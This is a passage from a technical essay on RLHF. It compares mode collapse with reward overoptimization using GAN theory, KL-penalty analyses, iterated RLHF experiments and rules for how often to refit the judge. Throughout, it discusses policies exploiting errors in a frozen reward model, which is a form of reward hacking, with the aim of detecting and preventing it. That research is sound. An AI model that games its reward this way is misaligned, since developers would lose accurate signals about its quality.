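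If strictness is the problem, the policy should stall at a high cutoff and recover at a lower one. Swapping verdicts should make the policy learn faster at the same cutoff if the problem is the judge's strength. Researchers would need to set the cutoff separately for each problem, because a single cutoff could give easy problems only passes and hard ones only failures.

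## Whether loss of variety and reward overoptimization are the same failure

Language models tend to become repetitive after RLHF. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern's website, describes a severe loss of variety and likens it to mode collapse in other generative models. Its examples include models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry. Overoptimization can look similar, because a policy that finds a weakness in its judge keeps exploiting it. If the two failures have the same cause, refitting the judge should fix both.

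### Why a generator repeats itself

Mode collapse occurs when a generator turns many different noise inputs into the same output. Goodfellow says complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, a generator might give all its images the same colors and textures, or produce many views of a single dog.

He suspects that the cause is the order in which the two networks respond to each other. In the ideal GAN, the generator solves

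min_G max_D V(G, D)

In this order, the discriminator responds last. If the generator makes too many pictures of one dog, the score for that dog falls, and the generator can do no better than match the data. Now swap the order:

max_D min_G V(G, D)

If the discriminator is held fixed, the generator's best response is to turn every input into the single image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

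In practice, both networks take gradient steps at the same time, which doesn't clearly favor min-max or max-min. Goodfellow says developers hope for min-max behavior but often get something closer to max-min. In that case, the generator produces one kind of image until the discriminator learns to reject it, then switches to another.

RLHF with a frozen judge and no KL penalty is the inner problem of the max-min version. For each prompt, the policy maximizes

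Σ π(y) r(y)

The expected reward is a weighted average of fixed scores, so it can't exceed the highest score, and the policy does best by always giving the top-scoring response. If several responses tie, any mixture of them is equally good, and nothing in the objective favors a varied one. In a GAN, repeating one image stops working once the discriminator learns to reject it, but the policy can repeat its top-scoring response for the rest of the run because the scores don't change.

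### What a judge can detect

A discriminator that keeps learning doesn't guarantee variety either, because a network of limited size can miss what is missing. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, compare a full distribution with a generator that can produce only m samples drawn from it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that if m is at least

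p / ε²

then, with high probability, no discriminator with p parameters can separate the two by more than ε. Showing the discriminator more real data doesn't help, because the number of parameters sets the limit.

With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 million samples. A generator that produces that many distinct images could still lack most of the variety in its training data. But the theorem doesn't explain a generator that produces only one dog, since a discriminator of ordinary size has enough parameters to detect that.

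One remedy for mode collapse, unrolled GANs, lets the generator anticipate the discriminator's next few updates. Goodfellow also describes minibatch features, which let the discriminator compare each sample with a batch of generated samples and a batch of real ones, using distances in its internal representation. The discriminator can then detect when a sample is unusually close to the generator's other samples. Goodfellow reports that this reduced mode collapse so much that errors in counting and perspective became the most obvious defects.

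A standard reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't compare a policy's responses with each other. If a policy writes the same excellent poem eight times, every copy gets the same high score. Suppose instead that two poems are equally good, and that the judge gives a poem one point unless a second sample from the policy is identical. A policy that always writes the same poem would average 0, while one that chose between the two with equal probability would average 0.5.

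An ordinary discriminator also scores one sample at a time, but continued training lowers its score for samples the generator overproduces, whereas a frozen judge's scores don't change.

### An example with four outputs

A made-up example can show how lost variety differs from an exploited error. A reference model produces four outputs, A to D, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9.9% and 0.1%. The developer wants the probabilities to be 30%, 40%, 30% and 0%. The judge scores each output by the logarithm of its target probability divided by its reference probability. Training then finds the policy that maximizes the average score minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

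The judge is right about every output in one case, and in the other its only mistake is giving D a ratio of 50 instead of 0.

| Judge | β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Correct | 0.5 | 9% | 33% | 57% | 0 |
| Correct | 0.25 | 0.4% | 10% | 89% | 0 |
| Wrong about D | 1 | 29% | 38% | 29% | 4.8% |
| Wrong about D | 0.5 | 4% | 13% | 22% | 61% |
| Wrong about D | 0.25 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

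With the correct judge, β = 1 recovers the target exactly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same kind of reward, which corrects for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely or too often, and also recovers its target. At lower values of β, the policy overshoots the target and produces mostly C. It has lost variety without exploiting any error, since C is a good output and the judge scores it correctly. The scores are too large relative to the penalty, and multiplying them all by β would recover the target at any β.

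With the mistaken judge, the policy at β = 0.25 produces D almost every time, which the developer never wanted. This is overoptimization, and it also reduces variety.

The KL penalty gives only weak protection in either case. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that this prevents mode collapse. The policy trained with the correct judge at β = 0.25 meets that condition, since it gives A a probability of 0.4%. But a batch of 16 samples from it would include A only 6% of the time, compared with 99.7% for a batch from the target.

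### What refitting changes

Refitting the judge corrects its mistake about D. At β = 0.25, nearly every new sample from the policy is a D, so the judge gets plenty of evidence about it. A discriminator would learn that D never appears in the target data. A preference model would need comparisons between D and other outputs. The policy now produces those other outputs only about 1.5 times in 1,000, so most of them would have to come from older responses.

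Whether refitting the judge helps the policy that gives too much C depends on what the judge estimates. If the judge is a preference model whose scores are already right, accurate new labels won't change them. The policy will still give C 89% of the time at β = 0.25, however often the developer refits the judge.

A discriminator's scores would change, because it compares the target with the policy's current output. At β = 0.5, for example, the policy gives A 9% of the time and C 57%. After the discriminator is refitted to that policy, the ratios behind its scores are 3.2 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.53 for C, so A now scores highest. If the policy then trained to its new optimum, with the same reference model and penalty, it would give A 93% of the time. A collapse onto A would replace the collapse onto C, much as in the cycle Goodfellow describes.

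Smaller steps avoid this. If the discriminator stays at its best response while the policy changes gradually, the policy settles where log(target/π) − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every output. Its probabilities are then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(1+β)) × target(y)^(1/(1+β))

At β = 0.5, this gives A 40%, B 38% and C 22%. At β = 0.25, it gives A 36%, B 39% and C 25%. Lowering β now brings the policy closer to the target, whereas with the frozen judge it pushed the policy further away.

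Developers who know the target can get the same effect without a discriminator. *MaD-RL* (2026) computes the reward from a known target distribution and a count of how often the model currently gives each answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing an outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that rare successes count for more. Both methods lower an output's reward as it becomes more common, which retraining on preferences does not do.

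### Variety after RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early study of how varied a model's responses are. It tested 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that summarized Reddit posts or followed instructions. For each of 500 inputs, it sampled 16 responses and measured how much they varied in wording, in meaning, and in whether they contradicted or implied one another.

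Compared with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF substantially reduced the variety of responses to the same input. It also made responses to different inputs more alike on some measures, though to a lesser extent. A GAN generator that works from noise alone has no prompt, so this distinction doesn't apply to it. A policy can give the same answer every time it sees a particular prompt and still give different answers to different prompts.

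The same RLHF models produced better responses than the fine-tuned ones, according to GPT-4, including on unfamiliar inputs such as news articles for a model trained to summarize Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues had chosen a KL weight of 0.05 partly to limit overoptimization. Variety therefore fell while quality improved, which would be surprising if the loss of variety were only a symptom of overoptimization.

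The choice of baseline affects such comparisons. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect variety differently, depending on whether researchers measure next-token predictions or complete outputs. A comparison with the original pretrained model would combine the effects of both stages. Kirk and colleagues compare with a supervised fine-tuned model, which comes closer to isolating the reward's effect.

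### Collapse with a correct judge

Programs can check answers to mathematics and coding tasks, which rules out most judge errors, but policies still lose variety on these tasks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes a checker that correctly marks every answer as right or wrong. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same right answer scores as well as one that varies among all the right answers. With a penalty, as its weight β falls toward zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. The right answers keep their original proportions relative to each other, so in theory the policy loses no variety among them.

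A real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly, and then it has to trade variety against correctness. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them right. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. By his figures, the narrower policy scores higher on the training objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

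GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself often calls for a narrow policy, even if training finds the exact optimum. They compare the probabilities of two responses under the optimal policy:

log(π*(y_1)/π*(y_2)) = log(π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2)) + (r(y_1) − r(y_2))/β

If the reference model gives two responses equally often, a lead of 0.1 in reward at β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one at any β.

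When the better response is rarer, β determines which one the optimal policy favors. In one of the paper's examples, the rewards are 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model gives the better response about one seventh as often as the other. The optimal policy favors the more common response when β is above 0.13 and the better one when β is below it. The two responses have similar probabilities only when β is close to 0.13.

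GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to generate 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers earned the same reward when correctly formatted. Across a range of KL weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favored.

The optimal policy can't fully explain this result. With equal rewards, it would keep the original model's proportions and so would never favor 2, but the remaining collapsed runs apparently did. Chance differences early in training may have decided which answer took over. The reward scored each answer correctly but didn't account for the instruction to be random, which no single answer can satisfy or violate.

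### Whether the direction of the KL divergence matters

Researchers disagree about why a correct reward leads to collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reverse KL divergence, KL(π || target), which standard policy training implicitly minimizes. This divergence heavily penalizes the policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target but penalizes it little for omitting likely ones, so the policy can settle on one good answer. The paper proposes approximating the forward divergence, KL(target || π), which becomes large when the policy omits likely outputs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue for alternatives to the reverse divergence.

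GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that the direction of the divergence matters mainly when a model can't represent its target. For instance, a single bell curve can't fit two separate peaks, so it has to cover one peak or spread across both. A flexible enough model can match both peaks with either divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that replacing the usual KL penalty with KL(π_ref || π) does not make training minimize a forward divergence to any fixed target. This result doesn't refute the proposal in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which changes how the policy matches its target and not just the penalty.

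Goodfellow reached a similar conclusion about GANs. Mode collapse also occurred in GANs that approximately minimized KL(p_data || p_g), although many people had blamed it on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For language models, the dispute depends on how closely a real policy can represent its target. If Dymetman is right that the mismatch between policy and target matters in practice, the direction of the divergence could matter too, even though it would be irrelevant for an ideal policy.

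### Restoring variety by changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the scores of good responses. The developer sets a threshold for a good response, and the method picks an anchor z, the good response that the reference model gives most often. Every other good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The bonus is larger for rarer responses and exactly cancels the reference model's preference for common ones, so all good responses have the same probability under the optimal policy. On the 1-or-2 task, many runs with MARA produced the two numbers almost equally often, with no loss of correctness.

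They also tested MARA on creative requests, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model. A second reward model, which took no part in training, then scored the responses:

| Training | Second reward model's score | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
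| RLOO, a similar method | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training reduced variety of meaning but increased variety of wording, so whether a policy has lost variety can depend on the measure. The second reward model's scores gave no sign that quality had fallen. They rose slightly after ordinary training, though by little more than their uncertainty. MARA improved these scores further and produced more kinds of answer, but did not restore the variety of meaning. The second reward model may share some of the first one's errors, so its scores are weaker evidence of quality than human ratings would be.

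### One cause or two

The best argument for a common cause is that the same factor, exp(r/β), drives both failures. As β falls, this factor gives an output with a modest lead in score nearly all the probability. In the four-output example, the optimization magnifies both C's deserved lead and D's undeserved one. A stronger KL penalty, or stopping early, would reduce both failures.

In a broad sense, a proxy reward can be said to have caused both failures, because the reward in the 1-or-2 task also left out something the developer wanted. But new labels on individual responses would correct the score for D without bringing back the missing 2s. A developer who treats the two as the same failure could keep paying for labels that don't address the loss of variety.

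Remedies for lost variety can also make overoptimization worse. Suppose the developer applies MARA to the four-output example and counts any output with a ratio of at least 1 as good. With the mistaken judge, B, C and D all qualify, so MARA gives D, the bad output, the same probability as the good ones. This lowers D's share from 99.9% to 33% at β = 0.25, but raises it from 4.8% to 27% at β = 1.

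Leo Gao's comment that mode collapse seemed largely unrelated to overoptimization is therefore half right. The failures are distinct because only overoptimization requires an error in the judge, but the same optimization pressure affects both. Each can also contribute to the other. A policy that exploits one overrated response loses variety, and a policy with little variety gives a refitted judge few different responses to learn from.

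The evidence that a policy can lose variety without exploiting an error is fairly good, because it includes tasks with checkable answers. The evidence that a policy can exploit an error without losing variety is weaker. A policy that pads every answer, as in the PARED experiments with a frozen judge, could still write a different answer each time, but Wiliński and colleagues reported results on length and quality, not variety.

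### Measuring them separately

On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can distinguish the failures by comparing two success rates. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. According to Li and colleagues, Pass@1 often rises while Pass@k falls. Dymetman writes that Pass@k sometimes drops below the original model's.

For example, suppose a model solves each of 100 problems in 10% of its attempts. Its Pass@1 is 10% and its Pass@50 is 99.5%. If, after training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, both figures are 60%. The model has become far more reliable, but it no longer finds some solutions that it used to find occasionally. Overoptimization instead lowers Pass@1 while the judge's score rises, as happened with the weaker frozen judges in Wang's experiments.

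On open-ended tasks, researchers need separate measures of quality and variety:

| Measurement | Variety lost, no error exploited | Error exploited, variety kept |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | Rises | Rises |
| Gold reward | Rises or holds steady | Falls |
| New labels on the policy's responses | Agree with the judge | Contradict the judge |
| Variety among responses to one prompt | Falls | Holds steady |
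| Effect of refitting on accurate preferences | Variety does not return | Gold reward recovers |

A policy may show both patterns, as D does in the example. Measuring variety only among responses that pass an independent quality check would then show how many different good answers the policy still gives. The measure also needs a correction for length, because overoptimized responses often grow longer and the number of distinct phrases depends on the amount of text. Kirk and colleagues used an adjusted count for this reason, along with measures based on meaning rather than phrase counts.

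## How often the judge must be updated

Refitting a judge requires new preference labels, and between refits the policy trains against scores that may be out of date. Developers therefore have to decide how much the policy may change before the next refit. GAN researchers face a similar decision when they choose how fast the discriminator learns relative to the generator.

### A game with two numbers

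A made-up game shows why the timing matters. Let x be how much longer a policy's responses are than they should be, and let y be how strongly the judge marks down extra length. Either number can be negative. The two players share one value:

V = xy − λy²/2

The policy changes x to lower V, and the judge changes y to raise it. The term xy is the policy's length penalty, and λ penalizes the judge for reacting too strongly. The solution is x = 0, where responses have the right length and the judge neither rewards nor punishes length.

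If both players follow their gradients, x falls at rate y and y rises at rate x − λy. With λ = 0, this is Garrido-Merchán's earlier game with the signs reversed. So x and y circle the solution when both learn, and x falls without limit when the judge is frozen at y = 0.5.

Adding a penalty of βx²/2 to the policy's loss stops x at −y/β, which is −0.5 when β = 1 and −5 when β = 0.1. Both values are still wrong, even though the penalty pulls x toward the right answer. A real KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model, whose outputs may also be the wrong length.

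Now suppose that there is no such penalty, and that the developer refits the judge at regular intervals. Each refit sets y to its best value for the current x, which is x/λ, and y then stays fixed for T units of time. Over that time x changes by −Tx/λ, so each round multiplies it by

1 − T/λ

The responses approach the right length only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires T to be less than 2λ. With λ = 1 and x starting at 1, two intervals give opposite results:

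| Rounds completed | x when T = 0.5 | x when T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | −3.38 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.06 |

At T = 2.5, every refit matches the judge exactly to the current policy, but the policy overshoots before the next refit, and each overshoot is larger than the last. Doubling the policy's learning rate would halve the longest safe interval, and doubling λ would double it. Whether a fixed number of policy steps between refits is safe therefore depends on how far those steps move the policy and how sharply the judge responds.

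### Separate learning rates

A GAN discriminator moves a little at each update instead of jumping to its best response. In the same game with λ = 1, suppose both players learn continuously, starting from x = 1 and y = 0. If the judge learns at a tenth of the policy's speed, x swings to −0.60 before turning back. At equal speeds, x reaches only −0.16, and if the judge is at least four times as fast as the policy, x approaches zero without overshooting.

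*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gives the two networks separate learning rates and uses a theorem from 1997 to prove that training converges. Each network's learning rates, summed over all training steps, must be infinite, so that its parameters can move as far as they need to. The sum of the squared rates must be finite, so that the effect of random errors fades. The ratio of the generator's learning rate to the discriminator's must also shrink to zero.

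For example, a(n) = 1/n and b(n) = 1/n^0.6 meet all three conditions. The generator's rate is then 16% of the discriminator's at step 100, 2.5% at step 10,000 and 0.4% at step one million. The generator eventually moves so slowly by comparison that the discriminator can stay close to its best response.

The theorem also requires gradients that change smoothly, which rules out networks built from ReLU units, a very common design. The errors from training on random batches must average to zero and have limited variance, and the parameters must stay within bounds. The most demanding assumption is that, for any fixed generator, the discriminator settles at a local optimum that shifts smoothly when the generator changes, and that a generator trained against this moving optimum settles too.

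Under these assumptions, the pair converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can reduce its own loss by slightly changing its parameters. The theorem does not guarantee that the generator matches the data at that point, and it sets no limit on how long training takes. It is still more realistic than the original convergence proof for GANs. As Padala and Gujar (2018) point out in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, that proof assumes the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, which is impossible in finite time.

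The discriminator is set to learn faster because the generator learns about the data only through it. Heusel and colleagues explain that a generator that learns too fast keeps driving the discriminator into new regions before using what the discriminator has already learned. If both networks learn on the same timescale, the theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a region around the solution, and that region can be very large.

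They found in experiments that separate learning rates improved the images, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares generated and real images using features from an image classifier, and a lower score means the two sets are more alike. On pictures of bedrooms, the best FID fell from 70.4 to 57.5 for a DCGAN and from 20.5 to 9.5 for WGAN-GP, a version of the Wasserstein GAN that limits the critic's slope with a penalty.

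The DCGAN results are hard to interpret, however, because the generator had the higher learning rate, 50 times the discriminator's on celebrity faces. Heusel and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem depends on how much the generator's updates disturb the discriminator. The loss, the size of the gradients and the design of the networks affect this too. Tuning the two rates separately clearly helped, but we can't tell from the rates alone which network was faster.

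### Anticipating the judge's response

A generator can also take the discriminator's next updates into account. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, let the generator G train on

f_K(G, D) = f(G, D_K)

where f is the usual GAN objective and D_K is what the discriminator D would become after K more updates against the current generator. The actual discriminator then takes one ordinary step. With K = 0 this is standard GAN training, and as K grows it approaches the ideal game, in which the discriminator always responds fully.

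Unrolling the discriminator differs from giving it K extra updates. The gradient of f_K has a direct part, which treats D_K as fixed, and an indirect part, which accounts for how changing the generator would change D_K. Extra updates supply only the direct part. The indirect part discourages the generator from concentrating on one output, because the discriminator would soon give that output a lower score.

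Metz and colleagues first tested the method on points drawn from eight clusters arranged in a ring. A standard generator moved from one cluster to the next and never covered more than one at a time, while a generator with ten unrolled steps spread out to cover them all. They then used images made by stacking three handwritten digits, which allows 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many the generator produced:

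| Unrolled steps | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

Looking five or ten steps ahead helped reliably, but looking one step ahead did not. Doubling the discriminator's relative size helped more than any amount of this unrolling, so looking ahead did not make up for a weak judge.

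The indirect part of this gradient has the same role as the part that Gauthier and colleagues say standard iterative RLHF leaves out. The indirect part is harder to compute in RLHF when people provide the labels, because no one can differentiate through a person's choices. A developer would need a model of how people would label the policy's next responses, and that model could have errors.

### Restraining the judge

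More recent work has stabilized GANs by changing the discriminator's loss. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, scored each generated sample relative to a real one. With their choice of loss, the discriminator is in effect trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, with the real sample as the winner. They added two penalties of the form

(γ/2) E[‖∇D‖²]

where ∇D is the slope of the discriminator's score with respect to the sample. The penalty called R1 averages over real samples, and R2 averages over generated ones. In the two-number game, y is the slope of the judge's score, so λy²/2 is a penalty of the same kind.

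Huang and colleagues prove that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and the learning rates are small, but real training starts much further away. On a dataset with the same 1,000 digit combinations, runs with R1 alone soon diverged because the discriminator's slope around generated samples exploded. With both penalties, training was stable, and the generator produced 693 of the combinations with the ordinary GAN loss and all 1,000 with the relative loss.

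They then built an image generator without the collection of tricks in StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN. It achieved an FID of 2.75 on a standard set of faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. GANs can therefore train more reliably than their reputation suggests, although the proof applies only near the solution. If reward models behave similarly, a developer who limits how sharply a judge's score can change may be able to refit the judge less often.

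### A fast policy and a slow judge

RLHF reverses the speeds that Heusel and colleagues recommend. The policy may take thousands of steps while the judge changes a few times or not at all. This order may still be sound. In the test game Heusel and colleagues ran, training converged whichever player was slower, although it took longer when the slower player was the one in the discriminator's role.

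Inverse reinforcement learning, which Finn and colleagues connected to GANs, also often changes its reward slowly. In its classic form, the algorithm first finds a good policy for the current reward, then compares that policy's behavior with the expert's, adjusts the reward slightly and repeats.

The size of each adjustment also matters in the two-number game. Suppose λ = 1 and a penalty with β = 0.5 lets the policy settle at x = −2y before each refit. If each refit moves the judge all the way to its new best response, y goes from 1 to −2 to 4 to −8. If each refit moves it only a fifth of the way, y goes from 1 to 0.4 to 0.16, and x approaches zero. A slow judge can therefore guide a fast policy as long as the judge keeps moving in small steps and the policy has a point to settle at between refits.

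Overshooting of this kind is mainly a risk for discriminators, because an ideal preference model's scores do not depend on the policy. But a reward model that is too small to represent people's preferences everywhere has to fit some responses better than others, so its best fit depends on the policy's data. Full refits could make such a model swing back and forth too.

### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

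*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested refitting the reward model, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. A new proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, learned from these labels. The policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps with a KL weight of only 0.0001. Most configurations had eight runs with different random seeds.

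Wolf and colleagues varied how each round used the results of earlier ones:

| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds combined | Combining all rounds worked best |
| Reward | Newest judge, an average of all judges' scores, the lowest of their scores, or a judge with averaged weights | Averaging scores or weights brought little benefit with small judges |
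| Starting policy | Previous policy, a blend of the previous policy and its own starting point, or the original fine-tuned model | Restarting from the fine-tuned model was most robust |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model kept a positive gold score at that divergence with all three ways of combining data. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and every design still showed a little overoptimization after the fourth.

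A judge trained on only the newest comparisons had no more data than the first judge, so fresh data helped even without an increase in quantity. The judge trained on all four rounds had about four times as much data, which probably explains part of its advantage. To separate the effects of freshness and quantity, researchers could compare it with a frozen judge trained on the same number of comparisons, all from the starting policy.

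The first judge may also have been unusually weak. In Gao and colleagues' setting, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and Wolf and colleagues' first judge had about half that many. Refitting might help less when the first judge has plenty of data.

The starting policy mattered a great deal. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The policy's outputs had become less random, so the new judge had fewer different responses to reinforce. Blending allowed gradual recovery on average, but it did not rescue the runs that had overoptimized most.

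Restarting discards the policy's progress but keeps what the judge learned from its mistakes. Much like the search model in Bukharin and colleagues' method, the discarded policies produce overrated responses for the next judge to learn from.

### Stopping before the peak

Gao and colleagues fitted the formula d(α − β log d) to reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This formula can be used to estimate what continued training could gain if each round ended earlier. In their runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The distance d therefore grew roughly in proportion to the steps, so distances from successive rounds should approximately add up.

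Suppose that a run of total length d has k equal rounds, and that a fresh judge with the same α and β starts each one. Adding up the k gains gives

d(α − β log d + β log k)

so refitting raises the final gold score by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a total distance equivalent to a KL divergence of 40, the final score is 0.49 with one judge, 2.68 with two and 4.88 with four.

These figures are optimistic. Under the formula, gains grow without limit as refits become more frequent, but the formula does not hold for very short rounds. A real judge's α and β may also change as the policy improves. Refitting more often does not raise α, which Gao and colleagues link to the effect of random noise in the scores.

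The formula assumes that the policy continues from round to round, which seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' results, where continuing the policy failed. The difference may come from when the rounds ended. With four judges, each round in the calculation covers a KL divergence of 2.5, well short of the 7.4 at which the gold score would peak. Wolf and colleagues' first round went far past its peak, so the next round began with a damaged policy that needed repair. They also conclude that stopping early matters more when the policy does not restart.

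### Reusing old labels

Developers can also adjust a judge to the current policy without collecting new labels. One standard correction, importance weighting, gives each old comparison more weight if the current policy would be more likely to produce it. If π_old generated a pair of responses y_1 and y_2, and π is the current policy, the weight is

π(y_1) π(y_2) / (π_old(y_1) π_old(y_2))

With enough data, the reward model then trains as if the comparisons had come from the current policy. The method works best when the policy has not changed much. For example, if a kind of response has gone from 20% to 40% of the output, its weight only doubles.

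Reweighting old comparisons becomes unreliable when the policy has learned to favor a kind of response that used to be rare. In the earlier example, one response in 10,000 had an odd feature, and optimization at β = 0.3 raised its share to 69%. A set of 10,000 old comparisons would contain about two pairs with such a response. Each of those pairs would get a weight of about 2,100, while every ordinary pair would get about 0.1. The two labels would outweigh the other 9,998 combined, so one mistaken label could ruin the correction.

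Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, used a simpler selection method. They paused training of the policy, a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model, and had it answer the prompts in an existing preference dataset. From about 75,000 comparisons, they kept 2,000 in which the preferred response, the rejected one or both resembled the policy's answer in style. They fine-tuned the reward model on these, resumed training the policy and later repeated the process. Between 29% and 49% of the selected prompts changed from the first round to the second, depending on the selection rule.

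After two rounds, the resulting policies won 53% to 59% of comparisons, as scored by Gemini 1.5 Pro, against a policy whose judge had learned from 2,000 random examples. The policies from two of the four selection rules won 55% of comparisons against a policy whose judge had learned from 75,000 random examples, and those from the other two won 41%. Each test had 1,000 comparisons, which gives an uncertainty of about three points either way, so the best results are probably not due to chance.

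The study is small, and by the second round each selected judge had trained on up to twice as many examples as the judge with 2,000 random ones. Still, it suggests that relevant old labels can be more useful than a larger number of random ones. Selection cannot help with an exploit that is not in the old data.

### Why opposite ratios can both work

The number of judge updates per policy update varies widely among successful methods. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody. Its reward came partly from frozen models that scored how well the chords fit the melody. Policies trained on that reward tended to repeat a few safe chords, so Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compared the policy's chord sequences with real ones.

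The discriminator was updated once every five policy updates for the first 200 policy updates. After that, it was updated only when the policy's average reward over the last three updates exceeded 1.0. The reward was −log(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a sequence being real, so a reward of 1.0 corresponds to a probability of 63%. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator was updated 67 times, 40 during the first 200 and 27 afterward.

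On test melodies, the policy with the discriminator scored 26.6 for diversity, compared with 20.8 for an otherwise identical policy without it and 27.9 for real music. The share of melody notes that belonged to the chord being played rose slightly, from 47.6% to 49.7%. Twelve experienced musicians also judged that it adapted faster than an earlier system, but that system had less training data, so the user study does not isolate the discriminator's effect. The reported ablations varied the discriminator's input and weight, among other things, but not its update schedule, so they are stronger evidence for adding a discriminator than for this update ratio.

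Heusel and colleagues report that the original WGAN-GP code updates the critic five times for each generator update on images and ten times on text. More updates bring a Wasserstein critic closer to providing a steady gradient that the generator can follow. But an ordinary discriminator that gets too far ahead can give the policy's outputs almost equal rewards.

Wu and colleagues' reward, −log(1 − D), makes this problem worse because, like D itself, it is nearly flat when the discriminator is confident that a sequence is generated. If they had used log D, as in the PARED experiments, a more frequent schedule might have worked too.

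The size of each update also matters. The music policy had a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, and the discriminator's was 180 times higher, so the discriminator learned less often but could change much more each time. Heusel and colleagues cut WGAN-GP's critic updates to one per generator update and gave the critic three times the generator's learning rate. The bedroom images improved in about the same training time.

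The right update ratio also depends on the model's starting point and the rest of its reward. A WGAN-GP generator starts from random weights and depends entirely on its critic, whereas the music policy had already learned from real songs, and its frozen rewards still guided it when the discriminator stopped. A ratio that suits one of these systems could easily fail in the other.

Wu and colleagues' rule of waiting until the policy catches up is easier to transfer than their ratio, but a preference reward model needs a different trigger. A high score from a discriminator shows that the policy is starting to fool it, whereas a high score from a reward model may only mean that the responses are better. A developer could regularly collect new preference labels on 200 pairs of the policy's responses and check how often the reward model agrees with them. A fall in agreement from 75% to 65% would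 be about three times the sampling error. Some of that fall might come from the responses becoming closer in quality, so the developer would also need to check how often people agree with each other on the same pairs before doing a full refit.

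## What keeps a retrained judge measuring quality

Even a well-timed refit can teach a judge the wrong thing. Fresh samples show the judge what the policy now produces, but not which of them are good. In the PARED experiments, demonstrations supplied that information. Newer systems get it from poor real examples, rule-based checks, verifiers or written penalties. One of them also shows that a judge can keep learning from fresh samples and still lead its generator to collapse.

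### Refitting a video judge

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested refitting on Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter generator that makes videos from text by starting with noise and removing it over many steps. The judge scores a partly denoised video in the generator's own compressed format, using features from inside the generator's network. The score's gradient passes back through the last denoising step, so the generator gets the same direct guidance as in a GAN and can also exploit the judge's errors very quickly.

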